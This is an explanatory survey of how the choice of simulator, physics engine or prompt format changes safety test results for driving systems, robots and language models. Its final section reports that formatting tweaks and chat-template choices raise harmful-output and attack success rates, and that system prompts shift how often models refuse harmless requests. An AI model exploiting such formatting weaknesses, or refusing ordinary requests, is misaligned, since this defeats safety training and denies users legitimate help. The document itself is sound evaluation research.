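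PeVi's detection result changed in 83 of the 275 PreScan tests that stayed critical, but in none of the 276 Pro-SiVIC tests that did. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain this difference, because it should have changed at least a few results in both sets of tests.

In 45 of the 83 changed results, PeVi missed the pedestrian in PreScan and detected her in Pro-SiVIC. In the other 38 the reverse happened, so Pro-SiVIC is not simply the more lenient simulator. Borg and colleagues suggest that the changes come from differences in how the simulators model the pedestrian's movement and the sensors, or from something in PeVi's own code. They did not test these explanations separately.

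The car's speed might explain why so many PreScan violations stopped being critical. In 181 of the 229, the car was going faster than 68 km/h. At that speed it covers almost 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a slight difference in timing is enough to turn a collision into a miss by a safe distance. But speed does not explain why the Pro-SiVIC tests that stopped being critical were mostly ones in which PeVi had detected the pedestrian.

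The 400 tests in each set also provide less evidence than 400 independent tests would, because the ten tests from one search often descend from the same earlier tests and may fail for the same reason.

An engineer who used only one of the simulators could misjudge what to fix. Borg and colleagues trained decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no rules, to describe when PeVi fails. The PreScan tree linked failures to fast cars. The Pro-SiVIC tree mostly linked them to pedestrians who walked in certain directions at more than about 1.2 metres per second. The only conclusion that held in both simulators was that PeVi fails at high speed. Every test at 72 km/h or more was a violation.

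### Distances transferred better than times

The three measures that guided the search varied widely in how well they transferred to the other simulator. The smallest distance between the pedestrian and the warning area was the most consistent, differing by no more than about 1 metre in 87% to 88% of tests, depending on the direction of transfer. The smallest distance between the pedestrian and the car was usually similar too, but differed by at least 4 or 5 metres in about 15% of tests.

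The simulators disagreed far more on time to collision than on any other measure. It differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of the Pro-SiVIC tests rerun in PreScan, and in about 30% of the PreScan tests rerun in Pro-SiVIC. Most of the remaining tests agreed to within half a second.

This split comes from how PeVi handles missing data. If the sensor does not detect the pedestrian, or the pedestrian stays far away throughout, PeVi records a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the sensor detects the pedestrian in only one simulator, the recorded time can be almost zero there and 4 seconds in the other, even if the pedestrian walked the same path in both. Borg and colleagues recommend measures that depend as little as possible on the simulator's own sensor models, and expect that dropping time to collision from the search would make the results more consistent.

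A measure can also be consistent because it is coarse. The distance to the warning area is presumably zero whenever the pedestrian walks into that area, whether the car hits her or misses her by 2 metres. A tester who relied on this distance alone would get better agreement between the simulators but learn less about how dangerous the encounter was.

The set-ups also differed in how the simulators sent data to PeVi, which could have affected the results. PreScan exchanges data with PeVi in step, while Pro-SiVIC broadcasts a message every 40 milliseconds whether or not PeVi is ready. PeVi's software was too slow to keep up and missed about one message in five. At the highest speed in the tests, the car travels 1 metre between messages and 2 metres when one is lost. The researchers ran every Pro-SiVIC test 20 times, used the most common result, and concluded that the lost messages had not affected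 the outcome.

They could not make the two worlds identical either. The PreScan pedestrian is a man who swings his arms as he runs, and the Pro-SiVIC pedestrian is a woman in different clothes who pumps hers like a sprinter. Pro-SiVIC has mountains on the horizon and a dirt strip beside the road. The radar and camera models also differ internally. Some of these differences are flaws in the comparison, but they are also typical of what changes when a company switches simulators. The study therefore measures the effect of switching the whole simulator and cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the physics.

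### The behaviour of other drivers

Changing only how the surrounding traffic behaves in a simulator can change the test result. Many simulators rebuild a scene from a recording of a real drive and replay the other cars' movements exactly as recorded. This works as long as the car under test behaves like the car that made the recording. If the tested car drives more slowly, the replayed car behind it keeps to its recorded speed and hits it.

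*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its simulator, also called AETHER, reconstructs recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and generates new camera images and laser scans as the test car moves through them. It can replay the other cars' recorded movements or let them react. A reacting car follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks its way, then brakes according to a standard car-following formula and later catches up with its recorded timetable.

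The researchers tested four driving systems on 55 scenes, with three slightly different starting positions or speeds for each. They ran each drive twice, once with replayed traffic and once with reacting traffic, for up to 12 seconds each time, which gave 656 usable pairs. A collision counted as the test car's fault unless the car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

| Share of the 656 drives with a collision | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic | Difference (95% interval) |
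|---|---|---|---|
| Test car not at fault | 29.7% (195) | 1.4% (9) | −28 pp (−38 to −20) |
| Test car at fault | 17.2% (113) | 21.2% (139) | +4 pp (−2 to +10) |

Li, Zhao and colleagues report the drop in not-at-fault collisions as 0.28, meaning 28 percentage points, which is a 95% relative reduction in the number of affected drives.

Almost all the collisions that disappeared were artefacts of the replay. Of the not-at-fault collisions with replayed traffic, 98% were rear-end collisions, and the test car had braked hard shortly beforehand in only 6%. Counting every collision would have penalised the driving system for many crashes that an attentive driver behind the car would have avoided.

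The abstract of *AETHER* also states that replay undercounts the collisions that the test car causes. Replay counted fewer of these collisions for all four systems, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The four systems ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although neighbors in the ranking were too close to separate.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reactions, because the reacting version can add vehicles when fewer than five moving ones are near the test car. The researchers also did not compare their reacting cars with real drivers. These cars follow a formula with no lapses in attention, so they probably cause fewer rear-end collisions than people do. The 1.4% could therefore be too low, even though the 29.7% is clearly too high.

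Replayed traffic can also hide a defect. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the live camera images in a driving system called DrivoR with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. The modified system also received its current speed, acceleration and route instruction. It knew the road layout but could not see any traffic. On NAVSIMv1, a popular test based on recorded drives, it scored 91.1 out of 100, compared with 93.7 for the original system with cameras. UniAD, one of the systems in the AETHER study, scores 83.4 on the same test with its cameras on.

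In NAVSIMv1, the system produces one plan for the next 4 seconds, and the simulator then replays the other traffic. If the car is already braking when the test starts, a system can often do well by continuing to brake. The blind system also drove more cautiously, which made it less likely to hit anything within 4 seconds. Removing the live images reduced the score much more on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, where the system has to keep responding as the scene changes.

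Adding traffic that reacts to the test car was not enough to expose the defect. In NAVSIMv2, a newer version that includes such traffic, the blind system still scored close to the original. Löwens and colleagues attribute the larger drops on the other two tests to more demanding scenarios and continuous interaction. For Bench2Drive, they also cite its longer routes and a starting speed that reveals little about what the car should do next.

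### Testing in several simulators at once

If simulators make different mistakes, a failure that appears in several of them is more likely to be the car's fault. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, use this idea in a method they call digital siblings. They applied it to lane-keeping systems, which are neural networks that steer a car from camera images, in the simulators BeamNG and Udacity. The method has five steps:

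1. Train the lane-keeping system on equal numbers of images from every simulator, so that it can drive in all of them.
2. Run a separate search in each simulator for roads on which the car leaves its lane.
3. Run the roads from each simulator in the other one.
4. Group similar roads by their number of turns and their sharpest curve, and calculate how often the car fails on each group in each simulator.
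5. Multiply the two failure rates for each group.

If the car fails on 80% of the roads in a group in BeamNG and 50% in Udacity, the combined rate is the product, 40%. If it fails on all of them in one simulator and none in the other, the combined rate is zero, so multiplying the rates removes any type of failure that appears in only one simulator.

To check whether the combined rates were more accurate, the researchers used as a reference a third simulator, which is a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy) of a real one-sixteenth-scale electric car. They tested two versions of each of three lane-keeping networks, one trained on ordinary simulated images and the other on images that a neural network had altered to look like photographs.

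In four of the six cases, the combined failure rates correlated better with the twin's than either simulator's did alone. For Nvidia's Dave-2 network with ordinary images, the combined rates had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. With the altered images, the combined correlation was only 0.42 to 0.46, and for one network it was lower than either simulator's.

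Biagiola and colleagues also tried a finer measure, how far the car strayed from the centre of the lane, and took the smaller of the two simulators' values instead of multiplying them. In all six cases, this combined value correlated with failures in the twin better than one simulator's value did and worse than the other's. On this measure, combining simulators helps a tester who might otherwise have chosen the worse one, but a tester who already knew which was better would have done slightly better using it alone.

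Digital siblings compares the simulators only after the searches have finished, so a search can spend hours refining a failure that exists in one simulator only. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, moved the comparison into the search. Their method, MultiSim, works as follows:

1. Generate 20 random roads and run each of them in two simulators.
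2. Record how far the car strays from the centre of its lane in each simulator.
3. Favour roads on which the car strays far in both, the two distances are similar, and the road differs from those already found.
4. Combine and alter the best roads to make new ones, and repeat until the time runs out.
5. Keep the roads on which the car leaves its lane in both simulators.

The researchers then reran up to three failures from each group of similar roads, five times each, in a third simulator that the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator.

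The gap between 70% and 47% overstates MultiSim's advantage. A failure found by MultiSim had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while a failure found in a single simulator had to recur in two more. If each additional simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, a single-simulator search would score 49% (0.7 × 0.7) even if it were just as good at finding failures. Digital siblings is a fairer comparison because its failures had also been screened using two simulators, and MultiSim scores only 5 percentage points higher.

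Results also varied widely around these averages. When MultiSim searched in BeamNG and Donkey, the simulator of the small electric car, 99% of the failures it found for Dave-2 were valid. With the same pair, only about 25% were valid for TCP, a network that also receives a planned route. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% valid, but the figure for Dave-2 with that pair was only 55%. A tester with a new driving system would not know in advance which pair to choose.

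For Dave-2, MultiSim took 35% to 56% of the available time to find its first valid failure, while searches in a single simulator took 22% to 26%. For TCP, MultiSim was faster on average.

### When agreement between simulators is misleading

Both methods assume that a failure in several simulators is a fault in the car, and that a failure in only one is probably a fault in the simulator. This assumption can lead to errors. Suppose, for example, that a real car would fail on 20 of 100 roads. Each simulator reproduces 80% of these failures and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other 80 roads.

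| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures reported, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car fails in one chosen simulator | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| It fails in both, and their errors are independent | about 13 | about 1 | 94% |
| It fails in both, and their errors are identical | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| It fails in either, and their errors are independent | about 19 | about 15 | 56% |

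If the simulators make independent errors, requiring agreement removes almost all the false alarms but raises the number of missed failures from 4 to 7. If they make the same errors, adding the second one doesn't change the results. A developer who has time to investigate only a few failures may prefer to require agreement. For a regulator who wants to know whether the car is safe, missing 7 of 20 real failures is probably worse than checking 15 false alarms.

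The simulators in these studies share features that could lead to the same errors. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies, while BeamNG models how they bend. The researchers deliberately gave all three the same appearance, with an asphalt road on green grass, and Sorokin and colleagues used sunny weather throughout. They also trained each network on images from all three simulators. These choices make the comparison fairer, but none of the simulators could reveal a failure caused by low sun, rain or a faded lane marking, so all three would record a pass.

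A simulator can also confirm failures for the wrong reason. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in BeamNG and Donkey. They suggest that this caused many of the failures unique to Udacity and may also explain why Udacity seemed so reliable for confirming failures from the other two. A car that struggles on most difficult roads will fail on most of the difficult roads where another simulator found a failure. The 99% confirmation rate for Dave-2 may partly reflect this, although the same simulator confirmed only about a quarter of the failures for TCP.

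A failure that appears in only one simulator can be real, because that simulator may be the only one that models the cause. Borg and colleagues note that PreScan concentrates on physics and Pro-SiVIC on accurate sensors. If a pedestrian's clothing reflects radar poorly, a simulator with a detailed radar model could reveal the problem while one with a simpler model shows a normal detection. Dismissing the failure because the simulators disagree would then discard the better evidence. Digital siblings and MultiSim both call for simulators that differ, but the more they differ, the more often a disagreement could be a real failure that only one of them can show.

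Disagreements also tend to occur where the car is close to its limits. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree about, so that MultiSim could skip them. It mostly picked out roads on the border between those the car could handle and those it could not. On such roads, a small difference in steering or grip decides the result. A real car varies in similar ways as its tyres wear or the road gets wet, so it may have little safety margin on a road that it passes in one simulator and fails in another.

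Borg and colleagues point out that if a system's performance does not carry over to another simulator, it would be overly optimistic to expect it to carry over to the real world. This is a good reason to distrust a pass that only one simulator gives, but a weaker reason to dismiss a failure that only one gives. Dismissing a real failure leaves a dangerous fault in the car, while investigating a false alarm only takes time. Testers could first investigate the failures that the simulators agree on and keep the rest to investigate later.

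### Comparing simulated and real driving

When two simulators disagree, only a comparison with reality can show which is right. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real tests. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses a real failure, from false alarms, when it produces failures that would not happen on the road. Earlier studies in the review found that only some failures from simulation recur on physical vehicles, and that simulators can differ both from reality and from one another.

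About three quarters of the 235 studies try to reduce the gap, most often by making the scenes, the other road users or the sensor data more realistic. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion or safety outcomes. Even these may not show that a particular difference changed a test result. For example, a simulator might produce nearly perfect images but still produce the wrong test result because its simulated brakes are too strong.

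Differences in camera images alone can greatly change how well a driving system detects objects, as the AETHER study shows. Li, Zhao and colleagues took photographs from real drives and had several simulators recreate the same views. They measured how well UniAD detected vehicles and pedestrians, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. UniAD scored 0.38 on the photographs, 0.27 on AETHER's images, 0.24 on HUGSIM's and 0.13 on NeuroNCAP's. The driving system and camera positions were the same each time, so the differences came from the images.

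These differences also affected where UniAD planned to drive. Its planned positions differed from those it had planned with the photographs by an average of 0.41 metres with AETHER's images and 0.80 metres with NeuroNCAP's. An error of 0.4 metres could decide whether a car clips a cyclist, though it may not matter on an empty motorway. AETHER's developers ran this comparison themselves, and it covers only 17 scenes. It also uses recorded photographs, so it cannot show whether a real car would have crashed.

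Small physical cars are a cheaper way to check a complete drive. They have real cameras, motors and steering, and a crash does little damage. Biagiola and colleagues chose the simulator of such a car as their reference partly because an earlier study had found no statistically significant difference in how three driving networks steered the physical car and its simulated twin. But similar steering over a whole drive does not mean both cars will leave the road at the same bend. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that success with a scaled car does not by itself show that a result transfers to a full-size one, which is much heavier and has different sensors.

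Full-size tests often mix real and simulated parts, and what they measure depends on which parts are real. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical car responds to a world that is partly or wholly virtual. If a virtual pedestrian steps out and the car brakes on a test track, the engineers learn how its real tyres and brakes perform, but not whether its camera would have detected a real person. PeVi only issues a warning, so such a test would leave out the function they wanted to test.

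## How does a physics engine change what a robot test reports?

Switching physics engines can change whether a simulated robot falls, hits something or exceeds a force limit, even when the robot and its controller stay the same. In one comparison, a humanoid controller that completed every test motion in its own simulator completed 23% to 50% of them in three others. An engine's settings often matter as much as the choice of engine, and two engines with closely matched settings can produce almost identical results. Very few experiments have measured safety across engines, so most of the evidence concerns rewards, task success and smoothness of motion.

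### Time step and integration rule

At each time step, a physics engine calculates each object's acceleration from the forces on it. The integration rule determines how the engine then updates the object's speed and position. Explicit Euler, also called forward Euler, moves the object at the speed it had at the start of the step. Semi-implicit Euler updates the speed first and moves the object at the new speed.

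Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² towards an obstacle 25 m away. The exact stopping distance is 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the vehicle loses 0.4 m/s per step and stops after 50 steps.

| Rule | Speeds used, in m/s | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 20.0, 19.6, … 0.4 | 25.5 m | Hits the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s |
| Exact solution | – | 25.0 m | Stops just as it reaches the obstacle |
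| Semi-implicit Euler | 19.6, 19.2, … 0 | 24.5 m | Stops half a metre short |

The error is half the distance the vehicle covers in the first step, so a step of 0.005 seconds would reduce the error to 5 cm. Developers don't make steps tiny because shorter steps need more computing time.

### Contact and friction

Contact is harder to simulate than braking because it changes objects' speeds almost instantly. Engines usually let two touching objects overlap slightly and then push them apart. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two popular engines handle this overlap. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes the overlap over several steps, while PhysX treats contact as hard and removes the overlap within one step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set.

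How quickly a physics engine stops a collision can determine whether a robot exceeds a force limit. For example, a 2 kg robot hand moving at 1 m/s might come to rest against a person's arm. If the engine stops the hand in one 4-millisecond step, the average force is 500 newtons. If it spreads the stop over 40 milliseconds, the average force is 50 newtons. With a limit of 150 newtons, the robot would fail in the first engine and pass in the second.

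Friction affects falls in a similar way. A foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds a limit that depends on how hard the foot presses on the floor. Some engines simplify the calculation by applying this limit separately along two perpendicular axes, which gives the foot up to 41% more grip diagonally. Default values also differ. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) describes MuJoCo's friction and damping defaults as stricter than those of Isaac Lab, a robot-training framework that uses PhysX.

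Physics engines can produce different results even without a robot in the scene. *RFW-W* (2026) dropped 2,257 virtual objects in four engines, from three heights and in five orientations, with the same physical properties and collision shapes each time. An object passed if it stayed within limits on movement, rotation and overlap in at least about half of its drops. For 81% of the objects, the result was the same in all four engines, and for the rest it depended on the engine.

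Zhou and colleagues showed how one such disagreement affected a benchmark score. In RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark that runs on PhysX, the robot controller LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. The can then sped up from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single physics step and flew out, so the benchmark recorded a failure. PhysX had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about 2 cm, because its collision detection mishandled very small triangles.

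The researchers then put the can in 300 positions close to the one that had caused the accident, with no robot present. PhysX with RoboTwin's settings threw the can out in 91% of them, compared with 5% for MuJoCo with default settings. But PhysX never threw the can out when they capped the speed at which it could separate objects at 0.1 m/s, and MuJoCo's rate rose to 42% when they made its contacts stiffer.

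Correcting the fault in PhysX raised LingBot-VA's score on five container tasks from 89 to 98 successes out of 100. The score of a second controller, HyVLA, rose from 90 to 94. LingBot-VA's score hardly changed on 39 other tasks, so the fault mainly affected tasks with thin-walled containers. These scores measure task success, but a safety rule against throwing objects would have attributed the same fault to the robot. Zhou and colleagues point out that SafeVLA-Bench, which checks existing robot benchmarks for safety violations, treats the simulated physics as correct.

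### Motors

A learned controller often outputs a target angle for each joint, and the simulator's motor model converts it into a turning force. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) describes two models of the humanoid robot Apollo. The Isaac Lab version leaves out joint friction, delays, and limits on the motors' force and speed. The MuJoCo version is more detailed, and its developers have checked it against the physical robot.

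These omissions can hide a fall. A robot that stumbles has to swing a leg forward quickly, and a simulated motor with unlimited force can always do this. With a realistic limit, the leg may arrive too late. Delays matter for collisions because an arm moving at 1 m/s travels another 2 cm during a 20-millisecond delay. Morgenstein and colleagues also warn that motor and friction values tuned for one simulator may not carry over to another, because the simulators implement them differently.

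### Moving a learned controller to another engine

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro ran an early test of this kind in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020). They trained controllers on five simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, using two or three learning algorithms per task. For every combination of task, algorithm and engine, they trained 100 controllers from different random seeds and tested each 100 times in every available version of the task.

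In a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 200, controllers trained in the Bullet engine with the TD3 learning algorithm averaged 182 in Bullet but only 2.4 in MuJoCo, where the pole fell almost immediately. TD3 controllers trained in MuJoCo averaged 199 there and 112 in Bullet. On other tasks, the results of switching engines ranged from near-total failure to scores as good as in the original engine.

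Other things changed along with the physics, however. In the Bullet version of a task with a four-legged robot, for example, most of the controller's inputs were dummy values. The study therefore measures the effect of switching to another implementation of a task, which may be a bigger change than switching the engine alone.

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test in which a humanoid robot had to imitate 14 recorded human motions. An attempt failed if, at any point, the robot's body parts were on average more than half a metre from where they should be. The table shows the success rates.

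| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, yet controllers transferred poorly between them. Sharing an engine is therefore not enough to make controllers transfer well if other parts of the simulation differ.

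Conversely, different engines can give similar results when the robot model and solver settings match. *∇Mimic* (2026) tested humanoid controllers under these conditions in two engines, NablaEngine and MuJoCo Warp. Fully trained controllers performed no measurably worse when moved from NablaEngine to MuJoCo Warp. But changing one setting within MuJoCo Warp lowered another controller's score from 0.87 to 0.75. That setting turns on collisions between the robot's own body parts, such as an arm striking a leg, which a test misses when the setting is off.

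In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) kept the robot's body and the task the same and changed only the physics engine. PhySA is a training method meant to make a humanoid walk more smoothly. The researchers compared it with an earlier method, using joint acceleration to measure jerkiness.

| Test | Training runs | Change in joint acceleration | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, main run | 1 | −59.5% | – |
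| MuJoCo, repeated from scratch | 3 | −7.2% | 0.45 |
| Isaac Lab, direct transfer | 3 | −2.2% | 0.71 |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness reward × 50 | 5 | −1.0% | 0.91 |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness reward × 60 | 5 | −1.1% | 0.87 |

A large improvement in MuJoCo disappeared in Isaac Lab, but it had already shrunk to 7.2% when the researchers repeated the experiment in MuJoCo, and with three runs that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore can't show that changing the engine removed a real benefit.

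Fu and colleagues got a clearer result by testing the time step. They retrained controllers in MuJoCo with a physics step of one sixtieth of a second, more than five times the usual length, and kept the number of decisions per second the same. Over three runs, joint acceleration was nearly five times as high. They explain that short steps average out the brief spikes at contact, while long steps do not. A robot could therefore meet an acceleration limit at one step length and badly exceed it at another. However, some of the increase may come from what the controllers learned, because each controller was trained and tested at the same step length.

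### How little is known about safety

Studies that record safety violations by one controller in two engines are very rare. Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) come close in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. They trained a controller to steer a four-rotor drone around obstacles in a simple simulator that uses explicit Euler integration with a step of 0.03 seconds and in which the drone turns exactly as commanded. They then ran the controller with the PX4 flight software in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator.

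| Average over 100 flights | Simple simulator | Gazebo with PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in following the target velocity (cost) | 0.068 | 0.077 |
| Safety cost, which rises near and inside obstacles | 0.669 | 0.863 |
| Deepest incursion into an obstacle | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm |

The penalty for flying inaccurately rose by 13%, while the safety penalty rose by 29%, so measuring only how well the drone followed its course would have understated the change in safety. The worst incursion in Gazebo was 97 mm. Tan and colleagues measure clearance from the drone's centre, so a drone of normal width would hit an obstacle well before its centre entered it. They suggest that sensor or motion noise and the different flight software caused the gap, so it is unknown how much of it comes from the physics engine.

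They also flew about a tenth of these test cases with a physical drone and recorded no incursions. On a separate course with 12 legs, the drone entered an obstacle's boundary once, by up to 8 cm. These flights are too few to tell which simulator estimates safety better.

Another reason not to infer safety from task success is that a simulator can predict a robot's success rate quite well but its rate of safety violations very poorly. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three controllers for a robot arm in four settings, with 30 attempts each in simulation and on the physical arm. Across the 12 combinations, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation for safety violations was only 0.09. With so few combinations, chance may explain part of the difference.

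One reason for the lack of evidence is that safety test suites usually come with a single engine, so anyone who wants to compare engines has to rebuild the tasks first. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) compared three suites that use a physics engine. Their own used Bullet, and the other two used MuJoCo. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) found that safety suites were still few and lacked a standard way to evaluate contact forces. This gap is serious because contact forces are among the quantities most likely to depend on the engine.

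### Randomising the physics

Developers often respond to uncertain physics with domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated conditions during training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists common choices, including mass, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise. A controller trained on many floors is less likely to fall on one that is slightly more slippery than expected. Testers can vary the same conditions to measure how much a safety score depends on them.

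Randomisation doesn't correct errors from the engine's own methods. In the braking example, varying the deceleration between 7 and 9 m/s² would spread the exact stopping distance from 22.2 to 28.6 m, but explicit Euler would still add about half a metre to every result. Lei and colleagues make the same point about contact solvers and motor models, which stay the same however widely a developer varies mass and friction.

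It also matters which parameters are randomised. *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) ran several simulations of a pushing task in parallel and checked which matched the observed motion. Varying mass and friction gave no stable answer, because the timing of contact mostly determined the outcome. Varying the distance at which contact begins was more informative.

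Lei and colleagues trained one controller in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time. It succeeded on 56% of attempts in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. They emphasise that this is 52.8 percentage points better than training in Isaac Sim alone, but of the three simulators, Isaac Sim alone gave the worst results in MuJoCo. The gain over training in Isaac Gym alone was only 6.4 points.

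Averaging safety costs over randomised conditions can also hide danger in one of them. Suppose the limit on safety cost is 10 and a controller's costs on four simulated floors are 2, 2, 2 and 30. The average is 9, so the controller passes, even though it is dangerous on the fourth floor. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary randomisation can underestimate the real safety cost in this way.

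Their remedy is to make the controller avoid situations that the simulator predicts poorly. At each step, the method simulates the next moment under several versions of the physics and measures how much the predictions vary. It then adds a penalty to the safety cost:

penalised cost = ordinary cost + λ × variance of the predictions

A larger λ makes the controller more cautious. A proof by As and colleagues shows that the controller stays within its safety limit in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's errors. But the method estimates those errors from how much predictions differ between versions of one simulator. A faulty contact solver would be the same in every version, so all of them could make the same wrong prediction, as driving simulators with a shared flaw can, and the penalty would be too small.

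## How far do prompt wording and answer format move a language model's score?

When researchers asked eight recent models the same questions in different but equivalent words, each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points. Changing the answer format can have a larger effect. On one set of sycophancy questions, five models resisted the user's opinion 34% of the time when they chose an answer from a list and 53% of the time when they wrote their own. The two versions also had different graders, so the gap does not show that the models behaved more safely without the list.

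### Layout, option order and worked examples

Early measurements found that changing a prompt's layout without changing its meaning can have very large effects on a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the separators between a label and its text, the spacing, the capitalization and the numbering of answer options. For example, "Answer:" might become "ANSWER" followed by a line break. Across 53 tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points. The largest gap they found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

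The score gaps between prompt layouts persisted in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and in prompts with more solved examples. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same layout does not guarantee a fair comparison.

A model can react to small formatting details because it predicts the next text from the whole prompt, including the punctuation, and different layouts go with different kinds of text in its training data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an extreme case in a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant. Changing only the punctuation and spacing at the start of the model's reply raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.2% to 42.4%.

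An instruction's wording can change the task itself. A model may choose "cannot be determined" less often when told to "choose the best answer" than when told to "answer only if the text supports it".

The order of the options matters because models can favour a letter or position regardless of the option's content. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found letters to be a more consistent cause than positions. If "unknown" is always option C on a bias test, a model that favours C will look unbiased. Evaluators can correct for this by trying every order, but the score then depends on how they combine the results. If each question has two options and a model always picks the first, it scores 50% when the evaluator averages over both orders, and 0% when a question counts as correct only if the model is right in both.

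Solved examples show the model what a proper answer looks like, but they can also suggest which answer is common. Three examples that all end in "unknown" could raise a BBQ score without making the model less biased. Li and colleagues compared prompts with zero, three and five examples, but drew only one set of examples for each number. Their results therefore do not show how much the choice of examples matters.

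### System prompts

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. Companies train their models to follow it, so it can change how readily a model refuses. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts fell into eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Models refused 20.8% of the time under the prompts that prioritised refusal, and 15.5% of the time under the other families. Both rates include responses to many harmless items.

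A model that refuses more may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate these possibilities with two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

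On average, c was 0.55 under the prompts that prioritised answering and 0.30 under those that prioritised refusal. It was higher under the answering prompts for all 13 models. The differences in d′ between prompt families were smaller, and their direction varied by model.

If d′ stays at 2.4, which is close to the average, the shift in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. A benchmark that contains only unsafe requests would show an 8-point gain in safety, even though the model had become no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Models also refused more readily when the prompt was more detailed, spelling out its rules and giving a default for unclear cases, but d′ hardly changed.

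The evidence is weaker for the most capable models in the study. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest. The set that all 13 models answered contains eight unsafe requests, so one changed answer moves a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests by 12.5 points. The labels are also uncertain. A person who checked 105 responses from these three models agreed with the automatic label on only 69%. Most disagreements involved responses that offered a safe alternative.

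### Chat templates

Before a conversation reaches the model, software uses a chat template to turn it into a single string of text, with markers showing where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Developers do safety training with a particular template, so a model may behave less safely when the markers are missing and the input looks like an ordinary document to continue. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that chat templates were generally safer than plain-text ones for chat models further trained on other tasks.

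Two sensible versions of a template can also give different results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several set-ups. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with the template recommended by Meta, the model's developer, 85% with the default template in Hugging Face's software, and 47% without a system message. A paper that omits these details could therefore be leaving out choices that change the attack success rate by 38 points. These figures come from one small model and one attack, so the effect may be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

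### Equivalent questions to recent models

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements. They worded the question in five equivalent ways and ran the models at temperature zero. The answer changed with the wording in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

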